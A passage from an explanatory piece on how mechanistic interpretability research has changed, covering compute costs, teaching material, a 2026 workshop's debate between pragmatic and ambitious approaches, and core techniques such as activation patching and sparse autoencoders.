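Other requirements have gone up. Interesting behaviour often appears only in large, recent models, which cost more to run. A researcher who claims that an internal method is useful also has to compare it with prompting or ordinary training, so they need to know how to use those methods well.

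Teaching material also has to keep up with the field. Callum McDougall wrote a new chapter on alignment science for ARENA 8.0. Nanda expected his advice on AI assistants to go out of date quickly. He also warned that people who follow the field from a distance are often well behind. This is a particular problem for those who rely on free material and have nobody to tell them what has changed.

Not all researchers have made this turn. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, whose previous event attracted over 600 people, say in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that they designed the 2026 workshop's programme to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches. A beginner will find respected researchers on both sides and have little basis for choosing between the two approaches.

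The choice may matter less at the start than it seems, because Nanda's 2025 list of essential techniques still includes activation patching, linear probes and the use of sparse autoencoders.
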